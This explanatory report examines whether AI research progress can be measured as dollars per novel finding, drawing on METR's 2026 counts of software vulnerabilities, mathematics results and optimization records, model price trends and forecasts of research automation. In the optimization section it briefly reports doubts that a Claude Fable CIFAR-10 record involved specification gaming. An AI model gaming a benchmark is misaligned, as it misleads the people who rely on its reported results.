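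The $1 million Millennium Prizes are a partial test of Silver's idea. In the 25 years after they were offered, people solved only one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, and Grigori Perelman, who proved it, declined the money. But a prize pays nothing to those who fail, and it doesn't free anyone from teaching while they work on the problem. Paying 60 salaries for a year would be a different incentive, and nobody seems to have tried it on the problems that AI has solved.

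### Research productivity over the long run

The best-known long-run data suggest that human research has become more expensive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

For the whole economy, growth means the yearly percentage increase in the output a given amount of labour and capital can produce. The economists estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. By this measure, US research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year.

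Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of components on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the mid-2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since researchers' wages had also risen, the dollar cost of each doubling must have grown even more.

If the cost of human findings rises in the same way, AI will become cheaper relative to people even at a constant cost per finding. Comparisons with human costs therefore need a date, just as those using API prices do.

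Critics question whether percentage growth is a good measure of ideas. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity tends to grow by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. A constant amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so part of the measured decline in research productivity may come from the choice of unit. That choice can't explain the whole decline, because each increase now takes many more researchers.

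*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, makes a criticism more relevant to the cost of findings. They matched US companies to their patents over 45 years and found that patents per researcher had increased. The relationship between patents and company growth stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents declined. If patents are a reasonable count of new ideas, slower growth doesn't show that each idea takes more work. But companies can patent smaller advances or split one invention into several patents, so the count may have risen without an increase in discoveries.

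## Counts of discoveries across whole fields

If AI has made findings cheaper, people should be making more of them. Totals for a whole field can show this even when nobody publishes their costs. These totals include everyone's public findings, whether or not they used AI. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) gathered the widest set of such totals.

METR's method is to plot discoveries over time and look for a change of slope around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might become visible. Whether anyone credited AI matters less, because a mathematician who works faster with a chatbot adds to the total just as an autonomous agent does. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's staff audited the results and warn that mistakes probably remain. METR found a sharp acceleration in discoveries of software flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and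 no clear acceleration in optimization (making algorithms faster or better).

### Software flaws

METR counted CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. It compared all of 2025 with part of 2026:

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Counted up to | Marked as AI-found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 | June 24 | 15 (42%) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | August 5 | 18 (46%), and perhaps 9 more |
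| Firefox | 210 | 342 | August 4 | 37 (11%) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | August 11 | 26 (1.3%) |

The last column probably understates AI's role. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, yet only 37 of the year's Firefox entries mention AI. Mozilla must have grouped many flaws into one entry, given them no entry, or left the model uncredited.

The curl figure has more than doubled since June. In May the team projected 55 CVEs for the year, and by mid-September it had published 45, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*. The October release added 24, as Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl 8.23.0*. Another 19 were due on December 9, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. That would bring the year's total to 88, nearly ten times the figure for 2025.

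The standard for counting a flaw as a vulnerability also changed during the year. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and the last report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Some of the 36 might have counted earlier in the year, because the project has since raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability. There is a limit to how far curl can raise it, because if the project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE, the finder can appeal and someone else will issue one (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*).

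The yearly total of CVEs across all software has roughly doubled since 2025. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 for 2026 by November 13, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A second counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. At mid-year, forecasters had expected only about 66,000 for 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

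Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks that AI accounts for most of the rise, although the company credits only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. If he is right, the rest of the AI-assisted findings would have to come from many other people with similar tools. Some of the increase comes from cataloguing old flaws, which raises the total without any new discovery. Help Net Security reports that two large cataloguers, including VulnCheck, expanded their operations and added old records. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention.

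### Exploited flaws

Catalogues of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly than CVEs, at least at first. According to VulnCheck figures quoted by METR, CVEs rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while known exploited flaws rose by 10%. The list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was on course to pass its 2025 total, but by a smaller margin than CVEs.

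Part of the reason is delay. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in early 2026, according to KIberblick, so many flaws published in the spring had not had time to reach the lists. Another reason is that many of the new flaws are useless to attackers. Stenberg complains that AI models build "crazy sequences or option combinations" which no real program is likely to contain. Attackers also don't need a large supply of new flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers think criminals may be using AI mainly to study published patches and attack users who haven't installed them, which takes no new discovery.

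Later figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, about two-thirds more per month than in 2025, when it counted 127 in the whole year. In November, VulnCheck reported that the exploited share was steady at 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far. Since the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too. It was therefore too soon in August to conclude that AI was finding only harmless flaws.

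### Mathematics

Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026, close to the 2025 average of 368 a month. In July they posted 743. METR treats the count as a starting point and not as an index of discoveries, since AI can help people write more papers without helping them prove more. A single company could also greatly inflate the count. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts, almost as many as all the combinatorics papers posted in July.

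Famous problem lists have the opposite weakness, because almost nothing on them ever gets solved. Up to August, METR found three AI-assisted solutions in 2026 on the five lists it checked:

- the Jacobian conjecture, from the 18 problems that Stephen Smale posed in 1998
- Problem 44 on Ben Green's list of 100, which Liam Price settled with GPT-5.4 Pro
- the half of Green's Problem 100 that asks whether every group is sofic

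Ma, Tang and Xu also resolved Green's Problem 90. His list had lost just under two problems a year since 2019, so three changes by August is a faster pace, but this could just be one good year. Solutions have become rarer on another list, the 78 questions of the Open Problems Project in computational geometry. Thirteen of its 17 solutions came by 2010, and AI contributed to none of them.

METR called the Millennium Prize Problems too sparse to show a trend, since people had solved only one of them. Within about three months of METR's note, AI systems had settled two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on Smale's list. Two solutions are still too few to estimate a rate, but METR's description of this evidence as "weak" was fair in August and would be too cautious now.

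There are enough Erdős problems to plot solutions over time, but the solution dates are unreliable. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom's website cites for it, although Bloom warns that the site doesn't record when problems were solved. A problem's status there may change decades after someone solved it. The resulting curve rises in 2026, along with a burst of solutions credited to AI. But it also rises in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that, so the 2026 rise is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks.

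A better series would start from a fixed list of problems and record each solution as it happens. FrontierMath Erdős comes close to this. Three-quarters of its problems were still open at the end of October. That is far from the most extreme forecast METR quotes, by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who in August expected 99% of current questions to be solved by the end of the year.

### Optimization

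In optimization, people compete to improve a number, such as the time a program takes or the strength of a chess engine. METR followed seven such records up to August 2026 and saw no clear change of slope in any of them:

| Series | Recent progress | Known AI contribution |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT (training a small language model quickly) | Regular since September 2025 | Five, a small share of the total |
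| CIFAR-10 (training an image classifier quickly) | Record time cut by about 23% | That record |
| Hutter Prize (compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia) | None since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi (a commercial solver for planning problems) | 0.6% faster in 2025, after 13.1% in 2024 | None |
| MIPLIB (best known solutions to standard planning problems) | Active, but below its 2019–2020 peak | None stated |
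| Stockfish (a chess engine) | About 50 rating points a year | One small speed patch |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Down 0.0024 in six steps since 2010 | None |

Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers takes roughly *n*^ω operations, where ω is called the matrix-multiplication exponent. The best proven upper bound on ω fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.371339 by 2024. AI has found better methods for grids of particular sizes, but those don't improve the bound.

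The nanoGPT record is the hardest to interpret. Training has become about 700 times faster since 2019, and METR can't rule out that contributors in late 2025 used AI without mentioning it. The CIFAR-10 competition hasn't acknowledged a later time of 1.828 seconds, achieved with Claude Fable, and there are doubts about whether that result involved specification gaming. Even if that time stands, neither AI improvement is especially large compared with earlier record improvements. Gurobi publishes one release a year, so a jump in 2026 would not have shown up yet.

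METR reasonably finds this flatness puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimization problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing. If records generally took so little computing to break, competitors should have been breaking them all year.

### Why the fields differ

METR offers four possible explanations, all of which bear on the cost per finding: differences in spending, in how hard the work is for AI, in how much people disclose, and in data quality.

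The evidence that spending drove the rise in discoveries is strongest at curl. On May 11, Stenberg wrote that Mythos had found a single flaw in the program. According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools, that post prompted many more searches. Six weeks later curl published 18 CVEs in one release, half of METR's total for the year to June. Models can't have improved enough in six weeks to explain that, so most of the jump presumably came from people deciding to look. Fear probably raised spending on older search methods too.

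Further searching of curl kept finding flaws after some good tools had stopped finding any. On August 24, Stenberg reported that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then submitted 29 reports, six of which became CVEs. AISLE has an obvious interest in this account, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with 35 published flaws, more than any other group or person has found in curl. A count of discoveries therefore depends on how many different searchers look as well as on how good each one is.

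Spending explains the optimization records less well. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who remarked that people had spent many tokens on nanoGPT with little to show for it and concluded that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead".

Ease of checking can't explain the difference between vulnerability discovery and optimization. METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026) shares the usual view that AI does best where a computer can easily check the answer, and it lists both among the areas where agents inside AI companies do well. The difference is more likely in how hard it is to produce a result that counts. Decades of old code contain a great many flaws, and any new one adds to the total, however minor, but a chess patch has to improve on the work of everyone who came before. The agents that failed to match a recent human training method in Epoch AI's test faced a similar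 hurdle.

Secrecy could hide progress in AI research itself. Google DeepMind has said that its system AlphaEvolve made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped the company generate text over 15% more efficiently. Companies have little reason to publish most such gains. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders develop frontier models, which may keep outsiders from breaking public records. These concerns don't apply to Stockfish or the matrix-multiplication exponent, because anyone who improved either would have good reason to announce it.

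Poor data seems the weakest of the four explanations for the flat optimization records. METR suggests that a field whose discoveries are hard to track will appear to accelerate less than it really does, which may be true of mathematics. But the Stockfish series is flat even though its data is about as clean as such data can be, with every version playing 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. The CVE catalogue has one of the steepest curves, despite its many backdated records and shifting standards.

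### Using a count without a bill

These totals don't give dollars per novel finding because they leave out spending. Suppose people spent $90,000 searching curl for flaws in 2025 and found nine, at $10,000 each. If finding the 88 flaws of 2026 cost $1.76 million, or $20,000 each, the cost per flaw would have doubled while the count rose nearly tenfold.

More money is certainly going into software security. Anthropic offered credits for Project Glasswing, and Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. The contractors' pay is a repair cost, but a bank that spends so much on repairs has probably also increased its spending on finding flaws.

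Counts can still test some claims about price. A fall in API prices can't be the main cause of the surge in software flaws, because cheaper computing would help a chess programmer as much as a security researcher, and the series did not all accelerate together. Totals can also cast doubt on a low price quoted for a few successes. If the five cheap optimization results from January were typical and people were willing to pay for more, many new records should have followed. They had not by August, which suggests that the five problems were unusually easy to improve, or that few people tried the same thing elsewhere.

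If each search had the same budget, the counts could be compared without a record of what was spent. For example, researchers could search one old version of curl for flaws every year on a fixed budget, roughly as Stockfish is tested against a fixed opponent. The count could then rise only because the search had become better or cheaper, provided that the newer models' training data didn't include descriptions of the flaws.

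## Whether the ratio can forecast research automation

Even a complete record of costs would describe only the past. To get from a falling cost per finding to a date for automated research, a forecaster has to assume five things:

1. Every figure in the series uses the same standard for a finding.
2. The figures follow a regular downward trend.
3. The trend will continue.
4. Cheaper findings reduce the need for human researchers.
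5. What happens in the measured fields will happen in research as a whole.

If each assumption had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

### The easy problems go first

A finding is novel only the first time it is made, so dollars per novel finding cannot be tracked over time on a fixed set of problems. Once a model has proved a conjecture, testing later models on it measures the cost of repeating a known result. Counting only new results requires changing the problems from one measurement to the next.

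OpenAI's announcements show how much the choice of problems matters. According to Leech and colleagues, the company's October release reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. If each attempt had cost the same in both cases, the cost per finding would have risen almost fivefold. This is much more likely to reflect a different list of problems than a worse model.

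A fixed list has its own problem, which Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare to picking fruit. Both authors work at METR. In their model, a person can reach every apple on the tree, while a robot picks faster but reaches only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is:

share left = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the spending on humans and AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it doesn't help find the high apples.

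Suppose a model can solve 32 of 100 open problems, and each $10,000 of computing solves half of the solvable problems that remain. The first $10,000 solves 16 problems at $625 each. The next three $10,000 runs solve eight, four and two, so the cost per problem rises to $1,250, $2,500 and then $5,000. If a new model can solve 64 of the original 100, including the 30 already solved, 34 remain, and the next $10,000 solves 17 of them at under $600 each. The cost per finding rises between releases and drops at each one, so a forecaster could find a trend in either direction by choosing the dates.

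The evidence for this pattern was good when Cunningham and Shetty published their note in April 2026. They describe an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, for a combined improvement of 11%, and many were simple adjustments to settings. They also quote Tao as saying that AI had helped to solve fifty-odd Erdős problems but that about six hundred remained. Since then, AI systems have settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The model may still describe what happens between releases, but AI's abilities have grown much faster than the April examples suggested.

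Drawing a new random sample of published conjectures every year would stop the list from running out. But mathematicians with AI will probably settle their easy conjectures before publishing them, which would make each sample harder than the last. Budgets and scaffolds would also have to stay the same from year to year, because in Adamczewski's trial on number sequences, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by about ten percentage points.

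### Too few points for a trend

Forecasters often extend cost trends for physical technologies. *How much has discovery accelerated?* includes a chart from the Santa Fe Performance Curve Database, which tracks the unit costs of 66 technologies. On a logarithmic chart, a cost that falls by the same percentage every year forms a straight line, which makes it easy to extend. This works best when the unit is the same every year, as with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, so it is less suited to mathematical results, which vary.

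No field has more than a few comparable costs per finding. First Proof's rounds in June and October come closest to a series, but two points aren't enough to support a forecast, especially since the problems and the scoring changed. If the computing cost per correct answer for OpenAI's model kept falling as fast as it did between those rounds, it would fall more than ninetyfold in a year.

Other fields have few or no data points, because dollars per finding can't be calculated until at least one attempt succeeds. Cryptanalysis got its first two figures in July 2026, and open-ended AI research still has none that most experts would accept.

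Even with more data, the trend might not be smooth. Cunningham and Shetty expect a jump with each generation of models, followed by sharply diminishing returns. They think total progress may still look smooth because companies release models often and keep updating their scaffolds. A smooth curve would then depend on the release schedule as well as the models.

### Falling prices and rising ability

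The best reason to expect cheaper findings is that running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, a study first released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, estimate how fast. They combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three tests. They then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell among the models that offered the best value:

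| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software includes values below 1, which would mean that the cost had gone up.

To find out how much of the fall came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which companies have to sell at close to cost because anyone can run them. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the science and mathematics tests. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the team attributes a factor of about three a year to better algorithms. On the mathematics test, prices fell by a factor of 11.7 a year for all models but 4.7 for open-weight ones, which suggests that competition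 also cut prices a lot. That part of the fall can't continue once companies have no profit margin left to cut.

Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI earlier found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, and doubted that the fastest falls would persist. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count how many tokens each model uses, and a newer model may cost less per token but generate far more tokens.

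*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracks the price per token within each class of model. The price halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle one. Prices in the most expensive class show almost no regular trend, because models that reason at length cost about 31 times as much as those that don't. This matters for discovery, which mostly relies on the strongest models. Gundlach and colleagues similarly find that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose by 3 to 18 times a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell.

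Cheaper computing and greater ability can therefore move the cost per finding in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 new problems each year, all equally hard. In the first year, each attempt costs $50 and ten succeed, so each finding costs $500. The next year, cheaper computing cuts the cost of an attempt to $10, and the model again solves ten. Each finding now costs $100, although the model can't solve any problem it couldn't have solved before.

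Now suppose the new model can also solve much harder problems, and the laboratory spends $20,000 on each of two successes. The total is $41,000 for 12 findings, or about $3,400 each. The cost per finding has risen almost sevenfold in the year when the model improved most. OpenAI's figures also rose in 2026, when the company went from its ten August results to Navier–Stokes.

Separate figures for easy and hard problems would avoid this confusion, and the trends may differ a lot. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. But these tests all have known answers. If the cost of solving an important Erdős problem fell 5- to 10-fold in a year, it would go from about $10,000 to between $1,000 and $2,000, but nobody has shown that it falls this quickly.

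### Cheap findings and human jobs

It may still make sense to pay people even if the cost of AI findings keeps falling. In the apple-picking model, a funder should spend on agents first if they start out as better value, then spend the rest on people once the next dollar would achieve more with a human. Suppose a mathematician could solve any problem on the example list for $4,000. The funder should stop paying for computing after the third $10,000, because the fourth would buy solutions at $5,000 each. By then the agent would have averaged less than $1,100 per solution, and comparing that average with the mathematician's $4,000 would wrongly suggest that the mathematician was no longer needed.

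Research also includes work that the cost per finding leaves out. Consider a team of ten, in which four people search for solutions and the other six choose questions, run experiments, check results and work out what they mean. If AI makes the search 100 times as productive, the output per person rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/100) ≈ 1.66

Making the search free would raise this only to 1.67. The computing cost per finding could fall by another 99% without visibly affecting the team. If cheaper results led funders to want more of them, the team might even hire more people.

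Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. They calculate the productivity of science by multiplying the productivities of these four stages. Taken literally, this formula is more optimistic than the team example, since a hundredfold gain in one stage would make science a hundred times as productive. But they expect slow stages to hold back the others and consider human judgment the hardest part for AI to replace.

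The economist Charles Jones has applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy and AI did all of it for free, output would rise by only 50%. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, automation raises output 4% above the level steady growth would produce after 20 years, and 19% above it after 40.

AI may take over the other tasks too, and Agrawal and colleagues don't rule this out. They assume, without proving it, that good judgment across all of science will remain hard for AI for about ten years. Some recent evidence is against this assumption. When Claude produced its new result about the zeta function, the person giving it instructions wasn't a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a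 single agent with a single prompt produced almost every result in the October release.

These cases show that AI can make good decisions while working on a given problem. They are weaker evidence that it can choose the problem, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI set the goals. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended AI research, and the agents did all the engineering but showed poor judgment about what to pursue.

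If AI does take over the remaining tasks, the effect could be sudden. In the example, output per person rises by a fifth when the automated share of the work goes from 40% to 50%, but doubles when it goes from 80% to 90%. The computing cost per finding might barely change during that second step, because it covers only the search, which AI took over long before. A forecast based on the ratio could therefore predict research automation too early and then miss the later jump in output.

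### Fields that are easy to measure

Cost per finding is easiest to calculate in fields where results are easy to count and check. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that most scientists' work doesn't reduce to a single number, and that solutions to the problems that do are usually easy to verify. AI also tends to do best on such problems. The ratio is therefore likely to fall first in fields that provide little evidence about the rest of science.

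Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the wider economy. They consider it plausible that progress could accelerate in optimization, coding and much of mathematics without accelerating similarly elsewhere. Narrow progress might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check, but a trend in the cost of proofs can't show when.

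Even within AI research, automating one process may not speed up the others. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stays there until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A cost per finding based only on the first process would keep falling after the spurt had ended.

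The contrast between software flaws and optimization records shows that having easily checked results isn't enough to make one field a guide to another, either.

More automation doesn't always mean faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that AI research may need more automation just to maintain its current pace. That would fit the long decline in human research productivity.

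### Other predictors

No published forecast of research automation appears to use cost per finding. Forecasters have mostly used test scores, surveys and economic models, which have advantages the ratio lacks.

METR's time horizon measures the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the horizon on research-like tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Even a weak model has a time horizon, so the series began years before any language model made a notable discovery. This makes the time horizon much better suited to early warning than dollars per novel finding, which is undefined until the first finding.

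Time horizons are still hard to translate into amounts of research. Cunningham and Shetty point out that an agent may improve a piece of software as much as a person could in a week, but running it again won't add another week's worth of progress, because it has already found most of the improvements it can find.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that METR's time horizon also began growing 40% faster that year. When two measures show a similar change, the change is less likely to come from a flaw in one of them. No second series exists for checking a change in the cost per finding. But the cost per finding is easier to interpret, since a point on the index has no obvious meaning for a laboratory deciding whether to hire someone.

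Survey respondents can consider all kinds of evidence, but the results depend on who responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance, and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave it 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Better evidence about AI's ability would change the forecasts, but most respondents would still doubt that progress would triple in speed.

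Economic models come closest to using the cost per finding. Cunningham and colleagues consider research and development automatable when, for the same cost, AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. Their definition therefore compares costs, but it covers technological improvements in general and doesn't count findings.

Their main question is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing. They estimate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They think the actual figure has been rising lately, and a rough calculation from the speed-ups that AI engineers report puts it at about 9%. The 15% threshold is also for accelerating progress, not automation. Research could be fully automated and still slow down if new ideas became harder to find.

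The calculation also depends on how well computing can replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call the best attempt to measure this inconclusive, and they found no public data on how much AI companies spend running models for their own research. The records needed to calculate cost per finding would help fill these gaps, though the ratio itself wouldn't.

### A million proved conjectures

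The most extreme published forecast in this area extrapolates from the number of results, not their cost. In August 2026, Naskręcki predicted that AI would prove over 1,000 conjectures a month, with faster growth in each cycle. He expected "at least a million proven conjectures and solved open problems" by the end of the year, including about 99% of the questions then open.

At a steady 1,000 a month, AI would have proved 5,000 conjectures from August to December. To reach the predicted million, the monthly number would have had to grow more than fivefold every month.

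Nobody counts every conjecture that AI proves, so there is no exact total. OpenAI's October release, perhaps the largest ever, covered 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of these, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. Even if all 372 counted as proved, reaching a million would take nearly 2,700 such releases.

The prediction that AI would solve 99% of open questions has also done badly. OpenAI's model got results on only 9% of the problems it tried, and most of Bloom's 68 problems were still open at the end of October. With less than four weeks of the year left, both parts of the forecast will almost certainly fail by a wide margin.

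Finding a million conjectures would be a bigger obstacle than paying for a million results. The Erdős catalogue, the pool of number-sequence conjectures and OpenAI's list add up to only about 8,000. AI would have to invent nearly all the rest, and most people wouldn't count those as open questions. OpenAI's October search is very roughly estimated to have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. At that rate, a million results would cost about $1 billion to $11 billion, which is a large sum but not an impossible one for the AI industry.

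Naskręcki was right about the direction, though. A forecaster who dismissed him completely would probably not have expected AI to settle Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. He also predicted that people wouldn't understand many of the new proofs, and that prediction looks much better than his numerical ones. He mistook a burst of results for a steady rate of growth, and a forecaster could easily make the same mistake with a sudden drop in cost per finding.

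### Better records

Two months before that forecast, Naskręcki helped write the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. It asks mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. It objects to companies announcing results through press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. It also calls for public laboratories independent of industry.

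These disclosures would help, but they wouldn't be enough to calculate an all-attempts cost. A paper normally reports a success, so its disclosure section would give the cost of that success. The declaration doesn't ask mathematicians to report the problems they failed to solve.

Adamczewski's approach addresses this more directly. A list of problems fixed in advance makes the failures visible. Published prompts and software let outsiders judge how much people guided the model and repeat the test with other models. Adamczewski released his evaluation code and recommends publishing more collections of conjectures in Lean for others to reuse.

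In its October release, OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems it had tried, which it hadn't done in August. But Leech and colleagues report that it published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. OpenAI also said that its important partial result on the Riemann hypothesis hadn't come from the standard procedure, so the release's average computing time is probably a poor guide to what that result cost.

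Records of failed attempts can be useful for more than calculating costs. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz hoped that OpenAI was recording everything that had gone wrong, since those records were probably more valuable to the future of mathematics than the successes. Mathematicians could use them to avoid dead ends, and forecasters could check whether a later model succeeds where an earlier one failed on the same budget.

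Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish the price and computing use of every test, because a higher score could come from a better model or just from more spending. They mention that Epoch AI often runs its ordinary tests 8 to 16 times per model. Doing the same with open problems would show how much of a difference in cost is due to luck, but eight attempts at each of Bloom's 68 problems, at $300 per attempt, would cost about $163,000 per model. Repeating the test on a random sample of the problems would be a reasonable compromise.

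Better records of discoveries still wouldn't show whether AI is replacing researchers. To show this, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running models, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes tracking computing as a share of total spending on AI research, since a rising share could indicate automation.

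Companies may be unwilling to publish such figures because competitors could use them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests sharing them with regulators or independent evaluators instead, perhaps through a trusted consortium.
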